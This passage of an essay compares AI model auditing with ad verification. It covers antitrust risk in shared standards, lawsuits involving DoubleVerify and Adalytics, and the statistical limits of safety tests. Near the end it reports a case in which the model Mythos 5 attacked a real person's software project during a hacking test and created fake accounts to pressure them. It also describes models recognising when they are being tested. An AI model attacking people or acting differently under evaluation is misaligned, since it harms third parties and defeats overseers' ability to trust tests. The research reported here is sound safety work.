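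The FTC dropped the demand the day after the April settlements, telling the court that they had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard". That helps NewsGuard's argument, because it suggests that keeping agencies away from the ratings was part of the purpose. The FTC could answer that the ratings were a tool of the conspiracy. Its complaint quotes a 2022 message in which Publicis told other agencies that clients could use NewsGuard through the Publicis exclusion list. NewsGuard told MediaPost that it doesn't work with the agencies that settled in April, but both statements can be true because they were made four years apart.

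A judge refused to block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not decide whether the FTC had retaliated. NewsGuard appealed, and in October the appeals judges questioned its lawyer about what harm it had suffered (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

Media Matters, a progressive group that reported on ads beside pro-Nazi posts on X, did better. In August 2025 a judge called the FTC's investigation of the group "a straightforward First Amendment violation" and blocked the demand for the group's records. The case ended in May 2026, after the FTC promised not to send a similar demand (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025)).

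### Which AI standards carry the same risk

The Proskauer lawyers write that the same pattern exists in other sectors, including technology, wherever competitors use a trade association to agree on a responsible standard that shuts somebody out. They advise companies to make competitively sensitive choices alone and to have lawyers set limits on what the association discusses. They do not discuss AI audits, but the pattern they describe could fit some of them.

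Standards from a developers' association come closest to the conduct that the FTC attacked. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on outside assessments is fairly safe, as long as each member decides whether to follow it. It would be much riskier if members agreed to hire auditors only from a shared list, because any auditor left off could call it a boycott. An agreement that four weeks of outside testing is enough would also be much riskier, because a developer that might have offered eight weeks to win over hospitals would have less reason to do so. This is the FTC's argument about lost competition on safety. A minimum that leaves every developer free to do more mostly avoids the problem.

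Some rules would both improve safety and weaken rivals. Suppose the largest developers agreed that no company should release a model it cannot later withdraw. This is a sensible precaution against a dangerous model, but it would also rule out every competitor that lets users download its models. A court would ask whether a narrower rule, perhaps one limited to models that fail a specified biology test, would protect the public nearly as well.

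Developers are also not protected from antitrust suits just because a government later adopts their standard. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association and voted down a proposal to allow plastic pipes in a safety code that many states and cities copy into law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the leading maker of the steel pipes was not immune from an antitrust suit over the vote. A 2004 law limits the damages against standards organizations that keep their process open and balanced, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

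Agreements among auditors also carry antitrust risk because auditors compete with one another, even though they have less market power than developers and usually want stricter rules. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC ruling against Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to their patients' insurers. The dentists said they were protecting the quality of care. If METR, Apollo Research and Transluce agreed that none of them would audit a developer without seeing its computing logs, the developer could make the same complaint as the insurers. But an auditor acting alone can lose the job if it insists on access that a competitor doesn't require. The auditors could publish a common form on which each states what access it had, as AEF-1 allows, and let customers decide how much an audit with limited access is worth.

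Government standards carry the least antitrust risk. A developer that obeys a law has not conspired with anyone, and US law generally protects companies that lobby for legislation together. The developers' engineers in California's working groups will only advise a state agency, but they would lose much of that protection if they then privately agreed on which auditors to avoid.

### When audit criteria look political

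Government standards are more exposed to politics than to antitrust law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A later president could keep the order but interpret "neutral" differently. An auditor that tested for political bias would then have to change its verdict or defend it against the government. Some White House officials already consider the AI safety groups too close to the leading developers, so political opponents could criticize the groups for that as well.

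Criteria about catastrophes should be easier to defend, because few people of any political view want a model to help make a biological weapon. Disputes are more likely when the same audit also covers misinformation, hate speech or bias. The brand safety floor initially covered subjects such as piracy and spam, and added misinformation four years later. The dispute over misinformation then discredited the whole alliance. AI auditors could reduce this risk by keeping separate standards and reports, so that an attack on a misinformation test would not discredit the biology results.

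Even a fair test can look partisan. Suppose an auditor checks whether a model repeats 100 false political claims, 70 popular on the right and 30 on the left. A model that repeats 10% of each group fails on seven claims from the right and three from the left. A critic could cite the seven failures to accuse the model's developer of bias, or the 70 claims to accuse the auditor. The auditor could defend itself better if it had published its rule for choosing the claims before testing. It should also avoid changing the rule to catch a particular developer's model, since emails about the change would resemble the ones about Breitbart. Musk, whose company sued the advertisers, also founded the AI developer xAI.

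The two 2018 documents suggest a way to divide the work. Private bodies can safely write the equivalent of the suitability framework, with common definitions, tests and error rates that let each hospital or insurer choose its own limits. Catastrophic risks also require a floor, because most of the people who would be harmed are not customers and have no say in those limits. A legislature can set that floor without violating antitrust law, and voters can remove its members if they set it badly.

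## Lawsuits between verifiers and their critics

X's lawsuit against advertisers helped close a standards body before any judge had ruled on the case. Lawsuits can also discourage research. In May 2025 DoubleVerify sued Adalytics over its report on ads served to bots, so anyone planning to criticize a verifier now has to budget for defending the criticism in court.

### What DoubleVerify objects to

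Most of the sentences DoubleVerify complains about may be literally true. Law professor Rebecca Tushnet summarizes its case against Adalytics in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). In one disputed passage, Adalytics wrote that hundreds of major brands whose ads contained DoubleVerify code appeared to have had ads served to bots in data centers. DoubleVerify concedes that its filter stops only 99% of known bots before purchase, so some ads do reach bots.

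DoubleVerify objects mainly to what Adalytics left out. The report quoted DoubleVerify's advertising for its filter but did not mention that DoubleVerify checks ads again after they run and removes known bots from the billable count. DoubleVerify argues that readers would conclude its services don't work and its customers regularly pay for bots. Adalytics came closest to making that claim when it wrote that log files and invoices "suggested that advertisers were billed". DoubleVerify says its stock price fell after the report, worried customers called, and its staff had to spend time answering the allegations.

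Adalytics based its defense on free speech. MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit* quotes a filing in which the company called the case "a textbook effort by a large corporation" to shut down criticism. Adalytics argued that the report covered only checks before purchase, as its title indicated, and never said that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for any specific ad. It also argued that its conclusions were opinions about undisputed data, which researchers should debate outside court. The report had entered public debate, and Senator Mark Warner asked two federal agencies to investigate whether verifiers had misrepresented their ability to detect bots.

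Adalytics also told the judge that it had acknowledged in the report that brands were possibly "not charged for some of the ads served to bots". MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge* prints what is apparently the full sentence, which ends by suggesting that in some cases brands "were in fact invoiced". A reader of the whole sentence would probably think that advertisers had paid.

### The April 2026 ruling

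On April 27, 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal court in Maryland let four of the five claims proceed.

| Claim | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False advertising | Adalytics misled customers in order to promote its own services | Proceeds |
| Defamation | The report falsely implied that DoubleVerify's services don't work | Proceeds |
| Injurious falsehood | DoubleVerify had to spend money countering the report | Proceeds |
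| Unfair competition | Adalytics competed by unfair means | Proceeds |
| Interference with business | The report cost DoubleVerify future business | Dismissed, because DoubleVerify named no specific relationship; it may try again |

The false advertising claim depends on whether a research report can be commercial speech. Chuang thought this one read more like an analysis of other companies' products than an attempt to sell Adalytics' own. But Adalytics competes with DoubleVerify, advertises on the website where it published the report, and had written there that it releases research partly to attract clients. Chuang found this enough for the claim to go forward. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* reports that DoubleVerify will need evidence that Adalytics published the report to promote its own products or services in order to win.

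Maryland law allows a defamation suit over a false implication even if every stated fact is true, but the plaintiff must make "an especially rigorous showing" that the author intended or endorsed the implication. DoubleVerify argued that a company claiming expertise in advertising technology would know how charges for bot traffic are removed from the bill, and that a DoubleVerify article had put Adalytics on notice two months before the report. It also said Adalytics had sent a draft to journalists without asking DoubleVerify for comment. Adalytics had included many warnings about how to read its data, but Chuang found that none specifically disclaimed the damaging implication. He also declined to treat the report as protected scientific opinion, partly because Adalytics had published it on its own website and not in a peer-reviewed journal.

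Chuang had doubts about DoubleVerify's case too. He did not find the allegations about intent "overly compelling", and he noted that DoubleVerify had not alleged that any material number of its customers leave the filter off. If nearly all customers use the filter, DoubleVerify code in an ad served to a bot is a reasonable sign that the filter missed the bot. DoubleVerify may have an answer, since in its 2025 rebuttal it attributed the 2024 examples to switched-off filters and test ads.

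At this stage, a judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and decide only whether they would add up to a valid claim, so the ruling does not establish whether the report was true. No later ruling or settlement appears to be public as of early December 2026. DoubleVerify's new owner, Nielsen, could still drop the case.

If the lawsuit continues, each side can demand evidence from the other, so a court might eventually bring together the records that nobody combined during the public dispute. However, much of this evidence could stay under seal, and a settlement would probably keep the records separate.

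### When research counts as advertising

Chuang's emphasis on competition creates a difficulty in any technical field, because the people best able to find a verifier's mistakes often work for its rivals. Two other rulings from summer 2026 suggest how these critics might protect themselves.

In the first case, a maker of grain-free dog food sued Hill's, which sells food containing grain, for citing published studies to suggest that grain-free food was linked to heart disease in dogs. A&O Shearman's *Tenth Circuit Holds That Published Scientific Studies Are Inactionable Opinion* (2026) explains that the appeals court protected the studies because they accurately described their data and methods and drew conclusions on a question that scientists still dispute. But the court let the suit against Hill's proceed, because Hill's had used the studies in its own promotion and they might have been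 too weak to support its claims.

Under this approach, Adalytics' findings from public bot records look fairly safe because anyone can check them. Its claim about billing, which relied on confidential logs and invoices, is more exposed. An AI auditor that finds a flaw in a competitor's methods should likewise publish its data and be more careful about quoting the finding on its sales page.

In the second case, the Chinese chipmaker Yangtze Memory accused its American competitor Micron of secretly funding a website that attacked Yangtze's chips. A federal judge in Washington ruled in August that the website's publications were political speech, because they mostly warned about national security and called for government action. In *anti-Chinese memory chips blog & report weren't commercial speech* (2026), Tushnet objects that almost any factual claim can be made political, so this reasoning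 could protect false advertising. The objection is persuasive. Micron does not have to defend a false advertising claim even if it secretly funded the website, whereas Adalytics, which published under its own name, does. But different trial judges heard the cases, and neither ruling binds the other court.

### FilmOn's labels

In an earlier case, the video streaming company FilmOn sued DoubleVerify in 2014 over its reports on websites, which gave each site's number of ad impressions and content category. DoubleVerify had labeled some of FilmOn's sites "Copyright Infringement" and some "Adult Content". FilmOn said that both labels were false and that advertisers had refused to work with it because of them.

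DoubleVerify defined its copyright label to cover sites "presently or historically" associated with unauthorized copying, and television broadcasters had sued FilmOn over an earlier version of its service. The label could therefore have been accurate under that definition even if FilmOn had stopped doing anything wrong. A client would have had to check the report's glossary to learn that the label included past conduct.

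DoubleVerify tried to end the case under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly dispose of meritless suits over speech on public issues and recover their legal costs. Two lower courts sided with DoubleVerify, and one compared the labels to film ratings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed them.

Cuéllar (2019), writing for the court in *FilmOn.com Inc. v. DoubleVerify Inc*, set out a two-part test. A judge should first ask which public issue the speech concerns, and then whether the speech contributes to public discussion of it. DoubleVerify's reports concerned public issues, namely online piracy and children's exposure to adult content, but they did not contribute to public discussion because the company sent them only to "a coterie of paying clients", who agreed to keep them confidential and used them for their own business.

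A report made for profit can still be protected. Cuéllar contrasted the case with one in which a waste company's consultant wrote a report, based on public records, arguing that a competitor had overstated how much waste it recycled. A public board changed its contracts and policies in response. The consultant's report was also commercial, but it informed the public about whether waste companies were meeting government standards.

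The Supreme Court decided only that DoubleVerify could not use this shortcut to end the case, not whether its labels were wrong. Even so, the law professor Eric Goldman said the ruling could make lawsuits over speech more expensive to defend, according to MediaPost's *FilmOn Can Proceed With Libel Suit Against DoubleVerify, California Supreme Court Rules*. Hearst, a publisher whose own magazines lost ads to blocklists, supported DoubleVerify in the case, presumably because it relies on the same law when people sue over its articles.

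The ruling gives verifiers one reason to publish their labels, which would also let websites find and contest mistakes. But a verifier might still prefer secrecy, because a false label that everyone can see does more damage than one that 50 clients can see, and could lead to a larger claim. The confidentiality terms may also prevent an advertiser from showing anyone a bad label it finds in its report.

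### The shareholder suits

Investors have sued DoubleVerify over its claims about itself. In its *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (May 2025), Electrical Workers Pension Fund, Local 103 alleged that the company had hidden how badly its business was suffering as advertisers moved to closed platforms. The fund also alleged that DoubleVerify had "systematically overbilled" customers for ads served to declared bots, and cited the Adalytics report.

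The report was a small part of the case. The fund sued on behalf of people who had bought stock up to February 27, 2025, a month before the report came out. Its opening summary listed stock price falls of 21%, 39% and 36%, all after disappointing results or forecasts.

The fund said Adalytics had claimed that DoubleVerify's services were ineffective and that its customers were regularly billed for bots. Adalytics denies implying this. If the fund's lawyers reached that reading independently, it supports DoubleVerify's argument about how people understood the report. But their wording closely matches DoubleVerify's own complaint from the same month, so one may have borrowed from the other.

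The lead plaintiffs withdrew the suit on December 22, 2025, but kept the right to refile it, according to DoubleVerify (2026). No court had ruled on the overbilling claim. Two weeks earlier, another shareholder, Susana Kaszirer, had sued DoubleVerify's executives and directors on the company's behalf, as PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims* reports. Her suit repeated the overbilling claim. The litigation note in DoubleVerify's annual report, filed in February 2026, does not mention her suit. Under Delaware law, shareholders usually lose the right to pursue such a case once a merger has turned their shares into cash, so the sale to Nielsen has probably ended her suit if it was still pending.

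Both suits came from investors, not from advertisers who had relied on a wrong report. An advertiser like the shoe company, which pays $7,000 a year, would soon spend more on lawyers, and without impression logs it would struggle to prove that a report was wrong. A customer that pays millions could probably negotiate a refund privately. The lack of advertisers among the plaintiffs is therefore weak evidence that the reports were right.

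### Who could sue an AI auditor

A developer that gets an unfavorable audit could sue the auditor, as FilmOn sued DoubleVerify. In California, the auditor's chance of getting the case dismissed early would depend partly on who had seen the report. A published finding that a model could help with cyberattacks contributes to public debate, whereas a confidential report to one insurer looks more like DoubleVerify's labels.

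People who relied on a favorable audit could also sue the auditor if it turned out to be wrong. A hospital might have bought an unsafe model because of it, or an insurer might have charged too little to cover the developer. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for negligence over a balance sheet they had certified for another company, though it allowed a claim of fraud. Courts have since disagreed about which outsiders can sue, so an AI auditor can't easily predict its liability.

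Liability is also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million per audit and has $5 million in assets. If a careless audit contributed to a $10 billion disaster, the victims could recover at most 0.05% of their losses from the auditor. Yet spending $2 million to defend itself against a groundless claim would use up the auditor's fees from two good audits. Insurance would help with both problems, but only up to the policy limit.

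Rival auditors are the third group that might sue. If Apollo Research published a criticism of another firm's audit, that firm could argue, as DoubleVerify does, that the criticism was an advertisement. California's anti-SLAPP law would offer the critic little help in some of these cases, because it excludes factual claims that a company makes about a competitor's services to win customers. METR would be harder to accuse of advertising because it takes no fees from frontier developers, although it competes for access and donations. The field is so small that if lawsuits silenced rival auditors, few people would be left who could check an audit.

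### Safe harbors and the liability gap

A safe harbor protects people from lawsuits or penalties if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would cover only auditors who follow established best practices, and it would have to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for harm.

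A developer could create a simple safe harbor by promising not to sue researchers or close their accounts, provided that the researchers stay away from other users' data and report dangerous flaws privately first. The promise would bind only that developer, so it would take a law to protect researchers from suits by others, such as a hospital or a rival auditor. Similarly, a promise from the websites that Adalytics studied would not have stopped DoubleVerify from suing Adalytics.

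The main objection is that auditors who can't be sued have less reason to be careful. Suppose an auditor skips an important test and the model harms a patient. If a safe harbor protects the auditor, and the developer persuades a jury that the clean audit shows reasonable care, the patient may recover nothing. California's SB 813 makes this more plausible, since it treats some audits as relevant evidence in such cases.

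Requiring best practices is meant to prevent this, but much of AI auditing has no established practices. The requirement would protect almost no one if interpreted strictly, and any auditor that copied its competitors' habits if interpreted loosely.

It may be better for the law to protect auditors' honest criticism but leave them liable for reassurances they had no good basis to give. A developer harmed by wrong criticism has the evidence and can reply in public, while the people harmed when an auditor wrongly calls a model safe can't see the evidence and may not learn of the mistake until someone gets hurt.

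False criticism can still ruin a small company, so this protection would need conditions too. Chuang's ruling suggests that critics could be required to disclose any competing products, ask the company for comment before publication, and say specifically what their evidence doesn't show. By DoubleVerify's account, Adalytics would have failed the second condition.

### What contracts let evaluators publish

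Developers often do not need to sue an evaluator, because they can remove a damaging sentence before publication. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually give evaluators non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the assessment's scope and timing, and what the evaluator publishes.

These contracts can restrict an evaluator more than defamation law does, because truth is a defense to defamation but generally not to breaking a confidentiality agreement. If METR had published the evidence that Anthropic redacted, it might have owed damages and lost its access even if every word was accurate. So even if developers never sue their evaluators, that would not show that evaluators feel free to criticize them.

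Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement and a structured chance for developers to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. For instance, a developer might get 14 days to respond to a draft. The auditor would decide which corrections to accept and could publish on the fifteenth day, with the developer's reply attached. Advance notice also gives the developer's lawyers time to threaten the auditor, so the developer should promise in the contract not to sue over findings the auditor reached in good faith.

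The developer would still need to protect real secrets, and the contract could list the permitted reasons for a redaction. It should also let the auditor publish the contract's clauses on redaction and publication, so that readers can learn of limits like the ones OpenAI placed on METR.

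## Where AI auditing is harder than ad verification

Some AI failures are too rare to turn up in a test, so even an auditor with the right to publish everything it finds can miss them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while models in use answer billions a day. An ad verifier can work at the scale of real use because its scripts run on the ads themselves. DoubleVerify, for example, billed for about 26 billion transactions a day in 2025.

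### Failures too rare to test for

A model that gives harmful answers at a rate p has a (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> chance of giving none in n independent tests. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests with no failures. If people read the answers at $1 each, that would cost $3 million for one type of failure in one version of the model.

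*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to existing sets of test requests. The widely used AdvBench has 520 requests, and the largest of the eight sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rates ruled out | Chance of this result if the model fails once in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | Above 1 in 174 | 95% |
| 2,100 | Above 1 in 701 | 81% |
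| 10,000 | Above 1 in 3,300 | 37% |
| 100,000 | Above 1 in 33,000 | Almost none |
| 3 million | Above 1 in 1 million | Almost none |

A clean AdvBench result is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would still nearly always pass. If users sent that model a million similar requests a day, it would give about 100 harmful answers.

The bounds in the table also depend on the tests being independent, but many test requests are variations on one another. If AdvBench's 520 requests came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide only as much information as about 150 independent requests, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

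A skilled tester who adapts to the model's answers can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur considers a campaign with a 90% chance of breaking a dangerous model and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. Finding nothing in this campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of tests for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests. These percentages are illustrative. To measure the 90%, an auditor would need a model it already knows to be dangerous.

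Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures instead. They estimate the probability that each request will produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the ten requests with the highest probabilities to a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and it can't account for an attacker who invents a new approach.

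Verifiers can't easily find very rare failures either. To show that a classifier misses fewer than one unsafe page in a million, people would have to read about 3 million pages. But at that rate, only about 100 of the shoe company's 100 million ads a year would run on unsafe pages, and the company might never hear about them. Advertisers have seldom needed verifiers to rule out anything so rare, so advertising is a poor guide to whether auditors can rule out a rare catastrophe.

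Advertising is a better guide to reporting a clean result. The Media Rating Council requires verifiers to tell vetted users what share of impressions the verifiers could judge. AI developers often leave out even the number of tests. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that a reported 0% may not even mean zero failures when neither the number of tests nor the rounding rule is given.

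### Tests that differ from real use

Even passing 3 million tests bounds the failure rate only for requests similar to those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test requests had a textual similarity score of 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries. The tests can still be useful, because the real queries came from ordinary users, and an attacker's requests may look much more like AdvBench. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare AdvBench with.

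OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last answer from ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write a new one, and used the rate of bad answers to predict how the model would behave after release. For misbehavior whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% when using prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

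Overall, the method did no better than assuming that nothing would change. In one large miss, it predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using its browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI can fix. They also acknowledge that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million.

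An outside auditor would need the developer's private conversations to get the best results. Predictions made from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions made from recent private data. Ad verifiers have the same problem on YouTube, where they depend on Google's data, so their experience there is a good guide for AI auditors.

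### Forbes's second website

Ad verifiers also deal with sites that look different to an inspector. Some "made for advertising" sites attract visitors by buying ads elsewhere and show them as many ads as possible. The research firm DeepSee found that many of these sites remove ads when someone types in the address but fill the page with them when someone arrives through a paid link.

Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* (2024) describes a similar arrangement at Forbes. Since at least 2017, the publisher had run a second version of its site at www3.forbes.com, where it turned articles into long slideshows. One reader who clicked through 52 slides about the world's richest people saw at least 201 ads. Forbes told search engines not to list the pages, and anyone who typed in the www3 address landed on the main site.

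Forbes had installed tools from DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle's Moat on its main site but not on www3, so the verifiers received less data about www3. Advertisers' own verification scripts still ran there, inside the ads. Some contained the main site's address even though the reader was on www3, but at least one client's script identified the true site. The verifiers therefore had data that could have exposed the problem, although Adalytics could not tell whether they noticed it or warned anyone.

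The wrong address came from the auction. In sales through the advertising company Media.net, four ad exchanges told buyers the slots were on the main site, so advertisers that had blocked www3 bought ads there anyway. Media.net blamed a coding error, and both companies denied doing it on purpose. AdExchanger's *Why Does Ad Tech Still Fail To Spot* reports that George Ivie of the Media Rating Council thought accredited verifiers should have caught the mismatch, whatever its cause. Adalytics' *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files* had already found wrong addresses over nine months of ad sales by Gannett, the publisher of *USA Today*. Verifiers had received data on those sales too.

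Forbes said that www3 had attracted only about 1% of its users. But according to Forrester's *Adtech Is Losing The Plot On Made-For-Arbitrage (MFA) Sites*, five advertisers found that 10% to 28% of the impressions they had bought on Forbes.com since 2022 had run there. These figures could both be true. For example, if 1% of readers saw 200 ads each and the rest saw seven, that 1% would account for about 22% of the ads. Forbes, quoted by Talking Biz News, called the press coverage "deeply misleading" and said it had not built the site to profit from bought traffic. It shut www3 down just before the Adalytics report came out.

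The Forbes case is therefore weak evidence that publishers hide from verification scripts, but strong evidence that verifiers can hold the relevant data for years without their clients learning of a problem. AI auditors could likewise have a developer's logs and fail to alert their clients to a problem.

### Models that recognize a test

A website's owner controls what an inspector sees, but an inspector who arrives through the same paid link as a customer sees the same ads. An AI model can recognize a test even if its developer wants the auditor to see its normal behavior. It might then behave better than usual because it is being observed, or worse because it treats the scenario as fictional.

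*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests by showing them 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. All three companies have released newer models since.

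Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference with GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The conventional tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations classified as tests came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

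Better design can remove many of these signs. In replayed conversations, the rate at which GPT-5.2 suspected a test was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success at the UK AI Security Institute, where four models did little better than chance at telling whether records of ordinary coding tasks came from the institute's test software or its staff's real work. But the two models compared on the institute's tests for sabotage of safety research could still recognize those tests when asked. Opportunities for sabotage are harder to make realistic than ordinary tasks because real users rarely offer them.

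Agents are harder to fool because they can inspect files and run programs. Williams and colleagues had one model simulate the responses of an agent's tools, then asked another model to judge which record in each pair was real and which was simulated. At first, the judge chose the simulated record as real in only 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after they gave the simulator the original records, a copy of the code, and other help.

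Telling a model that it is talking to real users doesn't reliably convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still judged the interaction to be a test 15% to 55% of the time. They did so more often when the text read as if an AI researcher had written it.

Auditors also can't easily tell whether a realistic test has succeeded, because a model may recognize the test without mentioning it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar except in one test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but the report cautions that not mentioning a test does not prove the model was unaware of it. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for other signs of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026)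 found that internal activity differed between test requests and real ones in all six models it examined.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and some evidence suggests it does. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed how safely it behaved. The UK AI Security Institute saw a more alarming case in July 2026 while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person into approving it, and in its reasoning it called its targets "personas".

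In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the task in a simulation to find out whether the model had honestly mistaken these people for part of the test. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was real or that the model was on the real internet. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They attribute this to the model reasoning toward whatever let it finish the task.

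Test awareness was also a problem in the simulation. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognized the simulation too often. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its conduct. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model says the test is not real. That is sensible, but it doesn't help an auditor decide how much to trust good behavior.

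For these reasons, the advertising record is a worse guide to testing models than to checking web pages. It does support checking models in real use as well as in tests, much as the scripts inside the ads ran on www3 itself. That means monitoring conversations after release, which raises privacy problems that checking a web page does not.

### Thousands of clients or a handful

Losing one of its hundred largest customers would usually cost DoubleVerify less than 1% of its revenue. An auditor with five equally large developers as clients would lose 20% if one left. If verifiers sometimes go easy on clients, an AI auditor has a much stronger reason to do so. Its dependence on each client is closer to a verifier's dependence on the few platforms that supply its data. A verifier that Google shut out of YouTube could not easily replace that data.

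Having few developers also makes government auditing more practical. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compared auditing in nine high-risk US industries and found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a few companies dominated and failures could badly hurt outsiders. In aviation, officials help design the audits and collect and judge the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors examine the products and officials check the auditors.

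Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and leave much of the work on company management and security to private auditors. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Their study describes how the industries it covers divide the work, but not which division works best. Still, it suggests that a private market like ad verification is an unusual model for a concentrated and dangerous industry.

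### Models that change during the audit

OpenAI released four main models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. A developer could therefore replace a model before an auditor finishes examining it.

Even a model that keeps its name may soon behave differently. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions and its users may explain much of this variation, but an auditor would have to account for it whatever the cause. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

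Web pages change, as AI systems do, but a verifier can recheck a page in seconds. Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring for the parts of an AI system that change quickly, a new review after a major release or incident, and occasional deep reviews of slower-changing matters such as management. Ad verification is a useful precedent for the automated monitoring, but not for the deep reviews. Problems can also go unnoticed when change is slow, since www3 lasted almost seven years.

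### Harm that nobody can refund

After the Forbes report, AdExchanger expected most buying tools to refund advertisers for the mislabeled ads. A refund covers most of an advertiser's loss when its ad runs on the wrong page. It would not compensate someone who caught a disease that a model had helped create, and that person may never have used the model.

How much testing is enough also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator that thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and thinks the model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. The regulator would need about 915 tests without a failure before approving the model. If the two possible rates were 0.01% and 0.005%, it would need about 92,000.

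Advertising improved partly through scandal. The YouTube boycott of 2017 hurt advertisers enough that they paid for better checks, and it involved no deaths. The most serious AI risks may not allow for learning this way, because the first scandal could be a catastrophe. The record of wrongly blocked news is more relevant, since publishers lost the revenue and had little say in the blocking.

### Where AI auditing has the advantage

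Unlike an ad verifier, an AI auditor can restart a model from the same point and change one detail at a time. The UK AI Security Institute did this with Mythos 5 and found that stronger evidence that its target was real did not stop it. The institute could also read the model's full reasoning. Nobody can replay a reader's visit to www3 with different ads, and the site is now gone.

The institute also published an account of what went wrong in its own test. Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident, and the institute is giving METR the records for an independent review. No outsider got comparable records in the 2025 dispute over ads served to bots. Comparing AI auditing to ad verification may therefore overstate how secretive AI auditing has to be, though Anthropic's redactions show that this openness has limits.

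Several important AI evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, have nothing to sell to the companies they test, and Li and colleagues released their software and data for anyone to use. All of them are therefore harder to accuse of promoting a rival product than Adalytics is, although METR still depends on developers for access.

Companies in advertising can drop accreditation when it becomes inconvenient, but Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. Some developers want audits anyway. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help them find problems before an expensive incident, win over cautious customers and defend themselves in court. A developer that wants these benefits has a reason to cooperate with auditors, unlike a site selling worthless ad space.

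But Forbes also invited verifiers onto its main site. A developer could similarly welcome an audit of the model it sells but exclude a more capable one that it uses only in-house.
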